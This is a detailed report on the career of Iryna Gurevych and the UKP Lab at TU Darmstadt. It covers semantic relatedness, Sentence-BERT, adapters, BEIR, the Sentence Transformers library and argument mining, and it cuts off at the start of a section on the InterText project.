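# Iryna Gurevych: her career in natural language processing and the UKP Lab at TU Darmstadt

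## From linguistics in Vinnytsia to a research lab in Darmstadt, 1998 to 2019

Iryna Gurevych is a computer scientist who works on human language. She is a full professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt), in the German state of Hesse, where she founded and heads the Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing (UKP) Lab. According to TU Darmstadt's *Prof. Dr. Iryna Gurevych*, she has over 400 peer-reviewed publications.

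Her field is natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that makes computers analyse and produce human language. Machine translation, web search and chatbots all draw on it. An older, overlapping name for the field, computational linguistics, suits her because she came to computing from linguistics. In 1998 she received a diploma with distinction in English and German linguistics from the State University of Vinnytsia in Ukraine. *Iryna Gurevych*, her member page at Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars, includes a CV that begins with that degree. Her doctorate and all the posts the CV lists up to 2019 were in Germany.

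Gurevych won two grants that shorten the path to a W3 professorship, the highest grade at German universities. Researchers can spend many years between the doctorate and such a chair working in other people's groups. The Emmy Noether programme of the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of research, pays early-career scientists to lead their own junior groups. The Volkswagen Foundation's Lichtenberg professorships went to researchers past the doctorate who had already drawn attention in a new field, according to *Mit dem Computer sprechen?* (2009), a TU Darmstadt press release about her group.

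### A grammar for currency questions

Gurevych wrote her doctoral thesis at the University of Duisburg-Essen on how a machine can understand spoken questions about a narrow subject, in this case currency conversion. Its title is *Analyse sprachlicher Anfragen in eingeschränkten Diskursbereichen*, roughly "Analysis of spoken queries in restricted areas of discourse". She modelled the questions that users might ask with a formal grammar, a set of explicit rules for building sentences out of parts. One such rule might join an amount, a currency to change from and a currency to change into. A program can use the rules to break a sentence into its parts and recover the request.

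Rules about word order alone were not enough, so her model combined syntax with knowledge of what words mean and how people use them in the situation. She laid out the work as a cycle of specifying, mining, designing and repeatedly evaluating the grammar. This approach is very different from a language model that learns from billions of words, but it already reflected one of her later concerns, that people phrase the same need in many ways and a system has to handle that variation.

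Sources disagree about when she finished her doctorate. TU Darmstadt's press release *AI-Based Text Analysis and Sustainable Security* (2022) and a biography published by the website Ukrainet in 2024 give 2001. The German National Library's record of her thesis, *Analyse sprachlicher Anfragen in eingeschränkten Diskursbereichen*, which VIAF lists under *Gurevych, Iryna 1976-*, gives 2003, as does her Academia Europaea CV. This report uses 2003 because a catalogue record of the thesis itself is better evidence than a press office's summary written twenty years later. However, the same CV lists her as a "post-doc" in 2001, when she joined the European Media Lab in Heidelberg, two years before the degree. She stayed in Heidelberg until 2005.

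### When did the lab begin?

Sources also disagree about the next few years. According to the Academia Europaea CV, Gurevych joined TU Darmstadt in 2005 as a postdoctoral researcher, became an independent group leader in 2007 and an assistant professor in 2008, and took up the W3 professorship in 2009. According to the university's 2022 press release, she started in 2006 as both group leader and assistant professor. The research centre emergenCITY, in which she takes part, also gives 2006 in its notice *Congratulations to Iryna Gurevych on the first LOEWE professorship*. The CV's date of 2005 is more credible than the press release's because the CV dates each post separately, while the press release combines two of them.

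The UKP Lab dates its "establishment" to "summer 2006" in *Post-Doctoral/PhD positions in "Natural Language Processing for Wiki-based systems" Darmstadt, Germany*, a July 2008 job advertisement by Torsten Zesch, then a doctoral student there (Zesch, 2008). A conference paper of June 2007 also supports a start before 2009, since its three authors give their address as the "Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing Group" within a unit called Telecooperation. The lab's present home page, *Welcome to the Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing (UKP) Lab!*, gives 2009 as the founding year, which can't be right if founding means the start of the group.

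Summer 2006 is the best-supported date for the lab's founding. According to some accounts, Gurevych founded it as head of her Emmy Noether group, which would mean 2007, when she received that award and first became an independent group leader. She became a W3 professor in 2009, but it is unclear whether the lab dates its founding from then.

The DFG funded Gurevych's Emmy Noether project from 2007 to 2015. Her Lichtenberg grant was 1,330,900 euros and ran from 1 July 2008 to 30 June 2013, according to the Volkswagen Foundation's *Educational natural language processing (e-NLP)*. Her university page lists both awards under 2007, but her CV dates the Lichtenberg professorship to 2008, which fits the foundation's starting date. The foundation wanted a chair linking NLP, artificial intelligence and e-learning, with research on how to extract knowledge about words and the world from the material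 that collects on learning platforms. By July 2008, according to Zesch, the lab also had applied projects funded by the Federal Ministry of Economics and by companies.

### Cakes, pastries and the encyclopedia

With this money, the early lab mostly used Wikipedia and its sister dictionary, Wiktionary, as sources of word meaning. Programs that process text need to know how words are related, for example that a baker has something to do with an oven. Until then, they had mostly taken such knowledge from wordnets, databases in which linguists sort words by hand into groups of synonyms and link the groups, for instance by placing a specific concept under a more general one. Wordnets were accurate but expensive to build and full of gaps, while volunteers were writing Wikipedia for free.

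The clearest case is career guidance. In *What to be?*, Gurevych, Müller and Zesch started from the complaint that school leavers tend to pick professions they have heard of, such as police officer or nurse, and never consider becoming an electronics installer, even though they can describe what they like doing. The German employment office already ran an online adviser, but users had to choose from 41 fixed keywords and experts had to tag every profession by hand. The researchers wanted to let people write a short essay instead, then rank the office's descriptions of professions by how well they matched it.

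A school leaver writes about cakes and an oven, but the description of the matching profession uses the words "pastries", "baker" and "confectioner". A search engine that counts shared words finds none and misses the right profession. The researchers therefore scored how related the words are instead, and compared two ways of computing that score.

The first used GermaNet, a German wordnet of about 40,000 synonym groups, and a formula that Dekang Lin had published in 1998:

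sim(c1, c2) = 2 · log p(LCS(c1, c2)) / (log p(c1) + log p(c2))

Here c1 and c2 are two concepts, and p is how often the words for a concept appear in a large collection of newspaper text. LCS is the "lowest common subsumer", the most specific concept that covers both. If the LCS of cake and pastry is something narrow like baked goods, it is rare, so log p is large in magnitude and the score is near 1. If the LCS is "thing", which covers nearly everything, p is close to 1, so log p and the score are both close to 0.

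The second way used the German Wikipedia and a method called Explicit Semantic Analysis (ESA), which Gabrilovich and Markovitch had just introduced. ESA treats each article as one concept and represents a word as a list of numbers, one for each article. A number is high if the word is frequent in that article and rare elsewhere. To compare two words, the program takes the cosine of their lists, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when no article contains both words.

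A toy encyclopedia with three articles, on baking, sugar and football, can illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers. The vector for "cake" is (4, 2, 0), for "confectioner" (3, 3, 0) and for "goalkeeper" (0, 0, 5). Multiplying the entries for "cake" and "confectioner" pair by pair and adding the products gives 12 + 6 + 0 = 18. Dividing that by the product of the two vectors' lengths, √20 × √18, or about 19, gives 0.95. The same calculation for "cake" and "goalkeeper" gives 0. "Cake" and "confectioner" score highly because they are linked to the same articles, not because of their spelling.

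There were again two ways to go from comparing words to comparing whole texts. The first averaged the lists of all the words in the essay, did the same for the description, and took the cosine of the two averages. The second scored every word of the essay against every word of the description, kept the scores above a threshold, and added them up, giving more weight to informative words. It then reduced this sum for each essay word that did not appear in the description, and again for each one that had no closely related word there.

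Before trying either measure on professions, Gurevych and colleagues tested the word scores on 1,008 multiple-choice questions from the German *Reader's Digest*, such as whether a muffin is a small cake, a plumbing tool, a killjoy or a wild sheep. The GermaNet measure could answer only 298 and got 153 right. The Wikipedia measure answered 789 and got 572 right, or 72 percent of those it tried. One human reader got 874 of the 1,008 right. The researchers called the Wikipedia result near human, which is generous, since over the full set it amounts to 57 percent against the reader's 87. The gap between the two resources is the more solid finding. On one set of 65 noun pairs, however, GermaNet's scores correlated more closely with human ratings (0.73 against 0.56). It was weaker outside such pairs, especially on relations between different parts of speech, such as a noun and a verb.

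For the main experiment, 30 people wrote essays about their professional interests, averaging 130 words, and the programs ranked 529 descriptions of vocational training for each essay. The programs that used relatedness outperformed a standard search engine on nearly every measure. Only they could suggest "information technician" to someone who wrote of an interest in "languages and IT". They also made mistakes when essays digressed. When one writer remarked that languages matter in a growing European Union, the programs treated this as a career interest. Results improved when the researchers used only the nouns, and much more when they replaced the essay with keywords from the employment office's list of 41.

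That last result needs some caution. The researchers had no career advisers to judge 529 trainings for 30 people, so they used the office's keyword system to determine which professions counted as correct. This gave queries made of the same keywords an advantage. The result was also slightly awkward for a project that set out to free users from the keywords. Gurevych and colleagues sensibly concluded that a program should extract the relevant interests from the essay before searching.

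### What the grants produced

Three final reports to the DFG cover most of this line of work. The researchers wrote them for their funder, so words like "successfully" are weaker evidence than the specific details.

The career-guidance grant ran from 2005 to 2016, and its work differed most from what its title described. DFG's *Semantisches Information Retrieval aus Texten am Fallbeispiel Elektronische Berufsberatung (SIR)* (2015) summarizes work on searching across languages, in which a user types a short, ambiguous query in one language to find documents in another. The team built a large translation dictionary from Wikipedia and the wordnets, found a way to generate extra context for short queries, and mapped the two languages into one shared space of meanings. They reported significantly better results than earlier methods on standard tests. The project also improved the expert-built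 GermaNet. Researchers used a partly automatic procedure to match more than 20,000 of its entries with definitions, checked the matches by hand, and added about 9,000 links to other languages, bringing the total to about 29,000. Verena Henrich, Erhard Hinrichs and Tatiana Vodolazova took such definitions from Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers.

The Emmy Noether project aimed to answer learners' questions. DFG's *Erschließung des lexikalisch-semantischen Wissens aus dynamischen und linguistischen Quellen* (2014) describes its approach, which assumes that somebody has asked the question before. The program searches question-and-answer websites for the same question in other words and returns the answer it finds there. This is the cakes-and-pastries problem again, applied to whole sentences. Other researchers had by then developed some of the new relatedness measures that the group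 had planned, so the group borrowed from machine translation instead. They collected pairs of definitions of the same thing from Wikipedia, Wiktionary and WordNet (the English wordnet), and trained a translation program on them as if one definition were a translation of the other, so that it learned which wordings can replace each other.

The group also expanded its original proposal to include judging the quality of what users write, because answers from the web are often wrong, and wrong answers are particularly harmful to learners who can't recognize them. It added methods for simplifying text as well.

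UBY, a database the lab presented in 2012, drew on both early lines of research. Dictionaries divide words into senses differently, so a program that needs all the available information about one sense, such as "to get" meaning "to understand", has to find that sense separately in every resource. The lab had developed a method for matching senses in WordNet with Wikipedia articles, and then generalised it to arbitrary dictionaries. According to the DFG's *Integrating Collaborative and Linguistic Resources for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2015), the report on a third grant, UBY links individual senses across ten resources in English and German.

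The same grant paid for a test of whether this linking is useful. One task was to decide which sense a word has in context, for example that "sold" in "Daimler sold Chrysler" is about commerce. Another was to label who does what, here that Chrysler is the goods. Programs learn both tasks from examples that people have labelled, and labelling by hand is slow. The researchers used the links in UBY to label text automatically, and reported that programs could learn well from the result in both languages. They used these automatic labels to complement the existing manual ones and did not argue for replacing them.

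### Software for other people's experiments

Much of this work produced usable tools. The Java Wikipedia Library (JWPL) lets a program read the contents of Wikipedia directly, and JWKTL does the same for the English and German Wiktionary. The lab released UBY free with the software to build and query it, as far as the licences of the ten resources allowed.

DKPro was the broadest of them. Analysing a text takes many small steps, such as splitting it into words and reducing each word to its dictionary form, and researchers in most labs rewrote these steps for every new project. DKPro packages them as parts that researchers can connect in any order. It is built on UIMA, a framework from IBM that defines how the parts pass on their results. According to DKPro's *About Us*, the project began in 2007, the lab made the first release in 2009 for internal use only, and the first open-source version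 came out in 2011. Developers from the University of Duisburg-Essen joined later, and in 2014 the lab opened the project to outside contributors generally.

Gurevych's lab used IBM's UIMA framework, and IBM gave her a UIMA award in 2007 and two more in December 2008, worth 20,000 dollars each. One of the 2008 awards was for a machine-learning extension of DKPro, and the other was for a university course on the subject. TU Darmstadt said no other group in the world had won two at once.

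### Growth to 2019

In October 2008 the lab advertised for "several PhD students" to work on word meaning, question answering and educational NLP (Bernhard 2008, *Support*). The educational work led to the lab's first big partnership, a 2012 alliance between TU Darmstadt and DIPF, a national institute for education research in Frankfurt, to bring computer science into the study of education. The lab's news pages for the period (UKP Lab, *Archive*) also record the launch in January 2013 of KDSL, a doctoral programme on discovering knowledge in scientific literature.

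Gurevych's role at DIPF is not quite clear. Her CV lists her as director of its Information Center for Education from 2012 to 2014, but TU Darmstadt's *Presse-Einladung* (2012), the invitation to the opening event, names Marc Rittberger as the centre's head. The imprint of DIPF's *Knowledge for Education* (2013) lists both among the seven members of the institute's board of directors. She may have been one of two directors at the centre, but the documents don't settle this.

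From 2014 to 2019 she also co-directed CEDIFOR, a centre she founded to help scholars in the humanities, social sciences and education use digital methods. The federal research ministry funded it.

The largest addition was a doctoral school called AIPHES (Adaptive Preparation of Information from Heterogeneous Sources). The DFG approved it in November 2014 with about four million euros for an initial four and a half years, as TU Darmstadt announced in *Wissensquellen effektiver erschließen* (2014). Heidelberg University and the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies were the partners. Gurevych was the spokesperson, the professor responsible to the DFG for the school. Heidelberg University's *DFG funds an interdisciplinary Research Training Group* gives the number of doctoral researchers funded by the programme as 11. Frank (2014), in *11 Ph.D. Positions in Darmstadt and Heidelberg*,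 advertised these as three-year posts starting on 1 April 2015.

The students were to work on a problem that journalists know well, which is how to turn many documents of uneven quality into one coherent dossier by a deadline. They began with programs that summarise many documents at once, and DIPF supplied German texts on education for practice. The UKP Lab was responsible for five of the school's research themes, according to the list in its *AIPHES*. One of them, choosing content with the help of linked dictionaries, continued the work on UBY. Another, "Deep Learning embeddings", replaces the hand-built dictionary with lists of numbers that a neural network learns from text. Sentence-BERT, the lab's best-known later result, belongs to the same family of methods.

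The sources also disagree slightly on when AIPHES ended. The lab's page gives 2021 as the end of the funding period, but DFG's *GRK 1994* is the better authority because it is the funder's own record. It lists AIPHES as running from 2015 to 2019, which fits four and a half years from April 2015.

By then the lab relied on many grants at once. DFG's *Professorin Dr. Iryna Gurevych* lists nine completed projects with her as applicant, including two on analyzing arguments, though some of the nine ended after 2019. A biography from 2023 or later, bepress' *Iryna Gurevych*, puts the lab at 40 full-time researchers.

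## Sentence-BERT, adapters and the lab's open software

The lab's early programs compared texts using Wikipedia articles and hand-built dictionaries. By 2019 a neural network could do this better. The year before, Google researchers had published BERT, a language model that learns by predicting words missing from a text. Other researchers fine-tuned BERT for their own tasks by training it a little further on labelled examples.

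BERT was very good at judging whether two sentences have similar meanings, but it had to process them together. A program joins the sentences into one input with a marker between them, and every layer of the network relates each word to every other word in both sentences. The network then produces a single score for the pair. This arrangement, called a "cross-encoder", produces no separate description of either sentence to store and reuse, so every new pair needs a new run.

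In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) calculated how long BERT would take to find the two most similar sentences in a collection. BERT must run once for each pair, and n sentences form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A collection of 10,000 sentences therefore requires 49,995,000 runs, which take about 65 hours on a V100, a fast graphics processor at the time. Matching one new question against the 40 million already on the website Quora would take over 50 hours.

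Nils Reimers, the first author, was a researcher in Gurevych's lab. The two proposed running the network once per sentence to get a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence, and then comparing these lists. For 10,000 sentences, the 10,000 runs take about five seconds. Comparing the fifty million pairs then takes only a hundredth of a second, because each comparison needs just a little arithmetic. With a suitable index, the time for the Quora search drops to a few milliseconds.

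People were already making sentence embeddings from BERT by averaging its outputs or using the output for a special first token. As far as Reimers and Gurevych knew, nobody had checked whether these embeddings were any good. They turned out to be worse than averaged GloVe vectors, a resource from 2014 that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context.

### Two copies of one network

Sentence-BERT further trains BERT's existing weights so that sentence embeddings can be compared. BERT processes each sentence separately and produces a vector for each word or piece of a word. Sentence-BERT then averages these into one fixed-length vector, which has 768 numbers in the smaller version.

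During training, two copies of the network that share the same weights (a "siamese" network) each convert one sentence into a vector, producing u and v. The rule for adjusting the weights depends on the kind of labelled data available, and Reimers and Gurevych used three such rules.

If the data sorts pairs of sentences into categories, the program puts u, v and the difference between them end to end and predicts the category:

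o = softmax(W · (u, v, |u − v|))

W is a matrix of extra weights, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. Training raises the probability of the right category. Afterwards W has no use, and only the improved embeddings remain. Removing the difference |u − v| lowered the score on development data from 80.8 to 66.0, presumably because it is the term that ties the category to the distance between the vectors.

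If people have rated how similar the sentences are, training instead reduces the squared difference between their rating and the cosine similarity of u and v. The lab had used the same measure for cakes and confectioners.

The last rule works on triplets: an anchor sentence a, a sentence p that belongs with it, and a sentence n that doesn't. Training minimises

max(‖s_a − s_p‖ − ‖s_a − s_n‖ + ε, 0)

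where s is a sentence's embedding, the double bars measure distance, and ε is a margin, which they set to 1. Suppose p lies at distance 2 from the anchor and n at 2.5. The result is 0.5, so training continues to pull p closer and push n away. Once n is at least 1 further away than p, the result is 0 and the triplet has no more effect. Triplets are cheap to collect. One existing set had about 1.8 million for training, each with two sentences from the same section of a Wikipedia article and a third from another section.

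For the main model they used the first rule and about a million sentence pairs from two public collections, SNLI (570,000) and MultiNLI (430,000). Each pair is labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. One pass through the data took less than 20 minutes. The new step was to start from BERT instead of the random weights used by InferSent, an earlier siamese network trained on the same collections.

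They tested the embeddings on seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The scores below are average rank correlations with those ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| BERT, output for the first token | 29.2 |
| BERT, averaged output | 54.8 |
| GloVe, averaged word vectors | 61.3 |
| InferSent | 65.0 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder (Google) | 71.2 |
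| Sentence-BERT, smaller version | 74.9 |
| Sentence-BERT, larger version | 76.6 |

The claim in the paper's summary that this speed comes "while maintaining the accuracy from BERT" is too generous. On one standard benchmark, Sentence-BERT and the cross-encoder were level when trained only on the benchmark's own data. When both were first trained on the million pairs as well, the smaller cross-encoder scored 88.3 and the smaller Sentence-BERT model 85.4.

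Sentence-BERT fell further behind BERT on a dataset of paired arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, in which two arguments count as similar only if they make similar claims for similar reasons. When trained on two topics and tested on the third, it scored about seven points lower than BERT. Reimers and Gurevych explained that BERT can compare two arguments word by word, while Sentence-BERT has to embed each one separately and still place arguments on an unfamiliar topic correctly. They also advised against using their embeddings as a general starting point for other tasks, and thought ordinary fine-tuning of BERT was more suitable for those.

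### Small additions to a fixed model

Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of BERT's weights, so each task requires another complete 440-megabyte copy of the model. Adapters avoid this by training a small set of new weights for each task while the original weights stay fixed. The idea came from outside the lab. Rebuffi and colleagues used adapters for computer vision in 2017, and Houlsby and colleagues brought them to language models in 2019. Gurevych's group worked on how to share and combine adapters.

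An adapter sits inside each layer of the network. It squeezes the layer's output h through a narrow bottleneck, widens it again and adds the result to what was there:

h + U · f(D · h)

D reduces 768 numbers to, say, 48, f is a simple non-linear function, and U expands the 48 numbers back to 768. Together, D and U have 2 × 48 × 768, or about 74,000, weights per layer. That is about 0.9 million over BERT's twelve layers, compared with about 110 million in BERT.

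*AdapterHub* (Pfeiffer, Rücklé and colleagues, 2020) compared such adapters with full fine-tuning on eight standard language tasks. The two methods scored within a point of each other on seven tasks, and on the eighth, which had a small dataset, the adapter scored 70.8 and full fine-tuning 66.2. Adapters also take up much less space. Two fully fine-tuned copies of BERT need 880 megabytes, and the same space can hold one copy and 125 adapters.

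AdapterHub consists of software and a website. The software adds adapters to Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used model library, with as little as two extra lines of code in a training script. The website lets people publish their adapters and search for others' by task or language. Like DKPro, the lab's earlier toolkit, AdapterHub was meant to save researchers from rebuilding what others had already built. Sharing is limited because an adapter works only with the particular model it was trained in.

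Jonas Pfeiffer, Andreas Rücklé and Clifton Poth, all in Darmstadt, share first authorship of the paper. Pfeiffer and Rücklé were doctoral students in the lab. Gurevych is listed last, after co-authors from New York University, Cambridge and DeepMind.

### Mixing what the adapters know

Adapters trained separately can't learn from each other, so a task with 200 examples can't benefit from a similar one with 400,000. The usual remedies had drawbacks. A model trained on one task after another tends to lose what it learned earlier ("catastrophic forgetting"). Training on all tasks together requires all the data at once, makes it hard to balance large tasks against small ones, and has to start over when a task is added.

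Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues released *AdapterFusion* as a preprint in 2020 and published it at a conference in 2021. They first trained one adapter for each task. They then froze the adapters and the original model and trained only a new layer that mixes the adapters' outputs to suit the target task.

The mixing uses attention, the same mechanism by which BERT relates words to each other. At each layer and for each word, h is the model's own output and z₁ to z_N are the outputs of the N adapters. Adapter n gets the weight

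s_n = softmax((hᵀQ) · (z_nᵀK))

and the mixed output is the sum of s_n · (z_nᵀV) over all adapters. Q, K and V are the matrices that the second stage trains. The weights s_n add up to 1, and an adapter whose output fits the current context gets a larger share. If no other adapter helps, the layer can rely on the task's own.

Average accuracy across 16 tasks was 75.5 percent with full fine-tuning, 76.1 with single adapters and 77.3 with the mixture. About nine tenths of the mixture's advantage over full fine-tuning came from three small datasets, including RTE, where accuracy rose from 65.4 to 76.8 percent. The mixture did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on six tasks, so the paper's statement that it "consistently outperforms" that method is too strong. The case for using it on small datasets is convincing, partly because the learned weights show which adapters the mixture relied on.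 In RTE, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the mixture drew heavily on the adapter for MultiNLI, a much larger dataset with the same kind of question.

The mixing layer is much bigger than the adapters it mixes. According to *I2I* (2023), a later paper on adapters, each task's layer adds weights equal to 20 to 40 percent of the original model's. After five tasks, the added weights outnumber the original ones, and most of the storage saving is lost.

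### A test on unfamiliar topics

By 2021 many groups were using embeddings for search. A program embeds every document in advance, embeds the query when it arrives, and returns the documents whose embeddings are nearest. Researchers usually trained these systems on a large set of questions and tested them on other questions from the same set. In those tests the systems easily beat BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. But most organisations have no training set for their own documents, so they need a system that works without one.

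Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) built *BEIR* as a test for this situation. They gathered 18 public English datasets covering nine kinds of search, such as finding evidence for a claim, duplicate questions, or papers on COVID-19. The collections ranged from 3,600 documents to 15 million. They then tested ten existing systems on these collections without further labelled examples. Most of the systems had been trained on MS MARCO, a set of some 530,000 web queries with matching passages.

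The measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system puts relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. If there is only one relevant document, the score is 1 when it is ranked first and 1/log₂(4) = 0.5 when it is ranked third.

On MS MARCO itself, BM25 scored 0.228 and the best neural system 0.413. On the 18 unfamiliar datasets the picture changed, as these five of the ten systems show:

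| System | How it works | Average against BM25 | Time per query | Index for 1 million documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Counts shared words | – | 20 ms (CPU) | 0.4 GB |
| docT5query | Adds likely queries to each document, then BM25 | +1.6% | 30 ms (CPU) | 0.4 GB |
| TAS-B | One embedding per document | −2.8% | 14 ms (GPU) | 3 GB |
| ColBERT | One embedding per word | +2.5% | 350 ms (GPU) | 20 GB |
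| BM25 + cross-encoder | BM25 picks 100 documents, a cross-encoder reorders them | +11% | 450 ms (GPU) | 0.4 GB |

TAS-B was the best of the four systems that use one embedding per document, but it beat BM25 on only 8 of the 18 datasets. The worst, DPR, which had been trained on other data, scored 48 percent below BM25. These results were uncomfortable for the lab because Sentence-BERT is the same kind of system. The best system overall used the slow method that Sentence-BERT was meant to replace, but applied it only to the 100 documents that BM25 had already picked. It improved on BM25 alone in 16 of the 18 datasets.

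BM25 also had an unfair advantage. Nobody can check every document for every query, so dataset makers use existing search programs to select candidates, and people judge only those. All other documents count as irrelevant. Since the search programs often matched keywords, a system that finds a good document with different wording gets no credit for it. Thakur and colleagues measured the effect on the COVID-19 dataset by judging 980 missing pairs without knowing which system had found them. BM25's score rose only from 0.656 to 0.668, while that of ANCE, one of the embedding systems, rose from 0.654 to 0.735. They tested only this dataset, so it is unclear how far the overall ranking would shift. The problem has less bearing on the finding that success on familiar data does not predict success elsewhere, since models with the same training data also differed widely from each other.

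Nandan Thakur, then at the UKP Lab, was BEIR's first author. By the time Thakur and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, Reimers had moved to Hugging Face and Rücklé to Amazon.

### What people use now

All these scores are now out of date. The leading embedding models of 2025 and 2026 are built from large language models of the kind behind chatbots. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes three from Alibaba, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion weights. Even the smallest is more than five times the size of the BERT that Reimers and Gurevych mostly used. Companies have also adopted such models. *Scaling Multilingual Semantic Search in Uber Eats Delivery* (2026) reports building the food-delivery service's search on an earlier Qwen-based model, because large models contain knowledge of the world that BERT-sized ones lack.

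Embeddings can also represent more than text. In March 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) announced a Google model that places text, images, video, audio and documents in one shared space, so that a written query can find a moment in a film. Handling more than text can slightly reduce accuracy on plain text. Alibaba's models for images and text score slightly lower on text than its text-only models of similar size, according to *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026). Small models are still useful, and Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma* presents a family that runs on everyday devices.

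The training has changed less than the models. Developers now mostly use contrastive training, which pulls matching texts together and pushes others apart, as the triplet rule did. It compares many more non-matching texts at a time and is often done in several stages. For fine-tuning language models more generally, LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, has largely replaced the adapters in AdapterHub's first release. Like those adapters, LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, but it learns a small correction to them that developers can merge into the model afterwards, so the model runs no slower.

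### The library moves to Hugging Face

Sentence-BERT has lasted best as software, which Reimers released as Sentence Transformers, a free library for using and training embedding models. According to Hugging Face, he introduced it under Gurevych's supervision, while TU Darmstadt's *UKP Lab transfers maintenance and further development of Sentence Transformers* (2025) names both as its creators. Gurevych called it the culmination of the whole lab's long work on semantic similarity, but credited Reimers with "a very timely discovery" and with making the tool so usable.

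In 2020 the library gained support for more than 400 languages, and in 2021 Thakur and Johannes Daxenberger helped to add cross-encoders. The lab maintained the library for over four years with public money from the DFG, the federal research ministry and the state of Hesse. Tom Aarsen, an engineer at Hugging Face, took over in late 2023, so the official transfer on 22 October 2025 mostly formalised the existing arrangement. The licence stayed the same, and anyone may still use and change the code.

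At the time of the transfer, the library had over 16,000 public models and more than a million monthly users. Aarsen (2025) counted over 270 million model downloads in the previous 30 days. That is about 270 per user, so most must come from programs that download models automatically. One reason for the demand is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant documents and passes them to a chatbot to base its answer on.

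The collection had grown to over 25,000 models by November 2026, according to Hugging Face's *SentenceTransformers Documentation*. The documentation's first example uses the smallest Qwen3 embedding model, but its example for reordering search results still uses a six-layer cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO, much like the one that performed best on BEIR.

On 3 September 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face, the library's new home, for about 12.9 billion dollars. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the platform would stay open and that nobody would need NVIDIA's hardware to use it.

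## Research on arguments, linked texts and misleading content

Argument mining is the automatic detection of claims, the reasons given for them, and the links between the two. Sentence embeddings can show that two sentences have similar meanings, but not that one gives a reason for the other. Gurevych's lab was working on argument mining by 2014, partly with money from her Lichtenberg professorship. The early goal was to help students write better essays. A program that recovers the structure of an essay could, for instance, point out unsupported claims.

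Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, labelled three kinds of parts. The major claim is the writer's position on the topic. Claims speak for or against it, and premises support or attack a claim or another premise. An invented essay about traffic can illustrate the labels:

| Text | Label | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Our town should close its centre to cars. | Major claim | The writer's position |
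| The streets would be safer, | Claim | For the major claim |
| because most injuries there involve cars. | Premise | Supports the claim about safety |
| Police reports blame cars for 40 of last year's 52 injuries. | Premise | Supports the premise about injuries |
| Admittedly, some shops would lose customers, | Claim | Against the major claim |
| but most shoppers arrive on foot. | Premise | Attacks the claim about shops |

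Every premise links to exactly one claim or premise, so the essay forms a tree with the major claim at its root.

The data were 402 English essays from a web forum where students post practice essays for language tests. They contained 751 major claims, 1,506 claims and 3,832 premises. Three annotators independently labelled 80 essays, and one of them labelled the other 322. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.88 for major claims and 0.83 for premises, but only 0.64 for claims, which they often confused with premises.

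### Choosing all the links at once

The program first marks which words belong to an argument and where each part begins. One classifier then predicts the type of each part, and another predicts which parts of a paragraph link to which. Their predictions can contradict each other. In development tests, the second classifier left 37 percent of premises without a link, although every premise must have one.

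Stab and Gurevych therefore added a step that chooses all the links in a paragraph together. Each possible link from part i to part j gets a weight:

w_ij = ½ · r_ij + ¼ · (s_j − s_i) + ¼ · c_j

Here r_ij is 1 if the link classifier predicted this link, and c_j is 1 if the type classifier called part j a claim. Otherwise they are 0. The "claim score" s is high for a part with many predicted links coming in and few going out:

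s_i = (in_i − out_i + n − 1) / (total + n − 1)

where n is the number of parts in the paragraph and "total" is the number of predicted links. An optimiser then picks the links with the highest combined weight. No part may have more than one outgoing link, and no chain of links may lead back to its start. Parts without an outgoing link become claims, and the others become premises.

Suppose a paragraph of the traffic essay contains only the claim about safety (A), the premise about injuries (B) and the police reports (C). The type classifier labels all three correctly, but the link classifier finds only the link from B to A. The claim scores are then 1 for A, 1/3 for B and 2/3 for C. The link from B to A weighs 0.92, so it stays. For C, a link to A weighs 0.33, while the correct link to B weighs −0.08. The program therefore adds the missing link for C, but attaches the police reports directly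 to the claim instead of to the premise about injuries.

This was a typical mistake. The program correctly recovered only 35 percent of the 98 test arguments that contained such a chain, which Stab and Gurevych attribute to weights that favour links to claims. Its results on the 80 test essays are below, measured by F1, which combines the share of the program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

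| Task | Simple rules | Program | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the parts | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Label their types | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Find the links | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Tell support from attack | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The program came close to the annotators on the first two tasks, but these figures somewhat overstate how well it did. For every task after the first, it started from parts that people had already marked, so its earlier mistakes didn't affect its later scores. Student essays are also formulaic, and rules such as "the first part of a paragraph is the claim" already do well on them. Attacks were rare and hard to recognise, with an F1 of 0.41 for the program against 0.70 for people. Stab and Gurevych expected less orderly texts, such as social media posts, to be harder, and did not know whether feedback based on these structures would improve students'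 arguments.

### Links between texts

Gurevych's project InterText ("Modeling Text as a Living Object in a Cross-Document Context") is about connections between texts, such as those between a manuscript, a reviewer's comments on it and the revised version. If a reviewer writes that "the sample is too small" without giving a page, for example, a program would have to find the passage that describes the sample and then check whether the next version changed it.

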